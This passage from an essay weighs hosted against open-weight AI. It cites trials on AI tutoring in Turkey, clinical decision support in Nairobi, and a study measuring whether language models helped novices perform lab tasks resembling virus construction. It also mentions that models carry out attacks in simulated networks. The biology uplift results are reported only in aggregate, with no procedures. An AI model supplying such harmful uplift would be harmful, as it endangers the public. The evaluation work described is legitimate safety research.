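*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Turkey that tested how pupils performed after losing access to AI. Nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils practised mathematics, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the hint-giving version. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had one, while the hint-giving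 version largely avoided this harm. In terms of the five questions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot had used a capability they couldn't keep, and had practised less of the skill they needed without it.

Using these models may carry less risk for professionals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The share of patients who said they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI staff helped write the study. Penda had also put considerable effort into getting clinicians to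 heed the warnings, so the software alone may not produce the same result at other clinics.

None of these trials compared a closed hosted model with an open-weight one. They estimate the gain from AI assistance over a guide, a normal school day or an unaided clinician, rather than over the best alternative today. The original GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 141. The Nigerian programme could probably now run on an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw, but it would still need computers, electricity and teachers.

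### Novices in a laboratory

The same comparison applies to harmful capabilities. A model that explains how to handle a virus adds little danger if a determined beginner can learn as much from the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models helped people with little laboratory experience do practical biology work. Between June and August 2025, 153 participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

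About four people succeeded with AI and five without, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The trial therefore makes a huge effect unlikely, but AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the researchers detecting it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Models of that period probably gave novices modest help with separate steps, but were not shown to help with the whole procedure.

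The trial doesn't show how much a newer model would help. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models when the trial began, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores about 159, and stronger models have followed. The participants were also novices with a few weeks to learn. A trained biologist might benefit more because they would recognise a bad answer, or less because they would not need as much help.

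Applying the result to other kinds of harm would be just as wrong. A novice in a laboratory has to pipette accurately, keep cells alive and notice contamination, and a chatbot can't do any of that for them. In AISI's simulated networks, however, the model carries out the attack itself.

### Spreading benefits and deepening dependence

Supporters of hosted access can point to the Nairobi bookkeeper, who pays the same price per token as a bank and doesn't need a server, engineers or capital. No earlier way of distributing frontier AI reached so many people so quickly. This claim is hard to dispute on the first of the five questions.

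Equal access doesn't produce equal results. The Kenyan trial gave every owner in the treatment group the same adviser, and the stronger businesses pulled ahead. People in richer countries also use the models far more. These differences weaken any claim that hosting alone closes gaps between rich and poor, but those who gain less can still benefit. The Nigerian pupils who started with higher marks gained most, but the others still learned more English than they otherwise would have.

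Critics worry more about who ends up in control. Pilz and colleagues describe how a leading developer can keep its customers even after competitors match its models. The developer can spread its costs over more users, use early profits to grow, and build the model into software that people already depend on, which makes switching expensive. A firm that has spent two years fitting its work around one assistant may stay with it for reasons other than quality. If the provider then raises its price or leaves the market, the firm has little bargaining power.

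Defenders of hosting can answer that few people worry about a bookkeeper's dependence on an electricity company, and that dependence is harmful only to the extent that the next best option is worse. For a single customer with its own test set and a second supplier, that difference is now fairly small, because open-weight models are only a few months behind frontier models and several hosts rent them.

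The answer is much less convincing for a whole country or profession. One firm can move to another host in a day, but if a government order cut off a hundred thousand firms at once, they would all compete for the same spare chips. AI providers also mostly lack the regulator and legal duty to supply that an electricity company usually has.

Anyone who dismisses dependence on closed models because open ones are nearly as capable is still relying on a handful of companies to keep publishing strong models. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon currently choose to do so, but a developer's policy can vary from one model to the next. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, in April 2026, only through its own service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but does not release some of the larger ones. Existing copies would remain usable if these companies stopped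 publishing, but they would fall further behind each month.

The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether people could still do the work without the model. Penda's clinicians would make more mistakes without their tool, but they would still know how to treat patients. The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot had practised less of what they needed for the exam. A ministry that puts a hosted tutor in every school can fairly easily sign a contract with a second provider. The ministry would also be wise to keep enough lessons and exams free of AI to notice if pupils were learning less without it.
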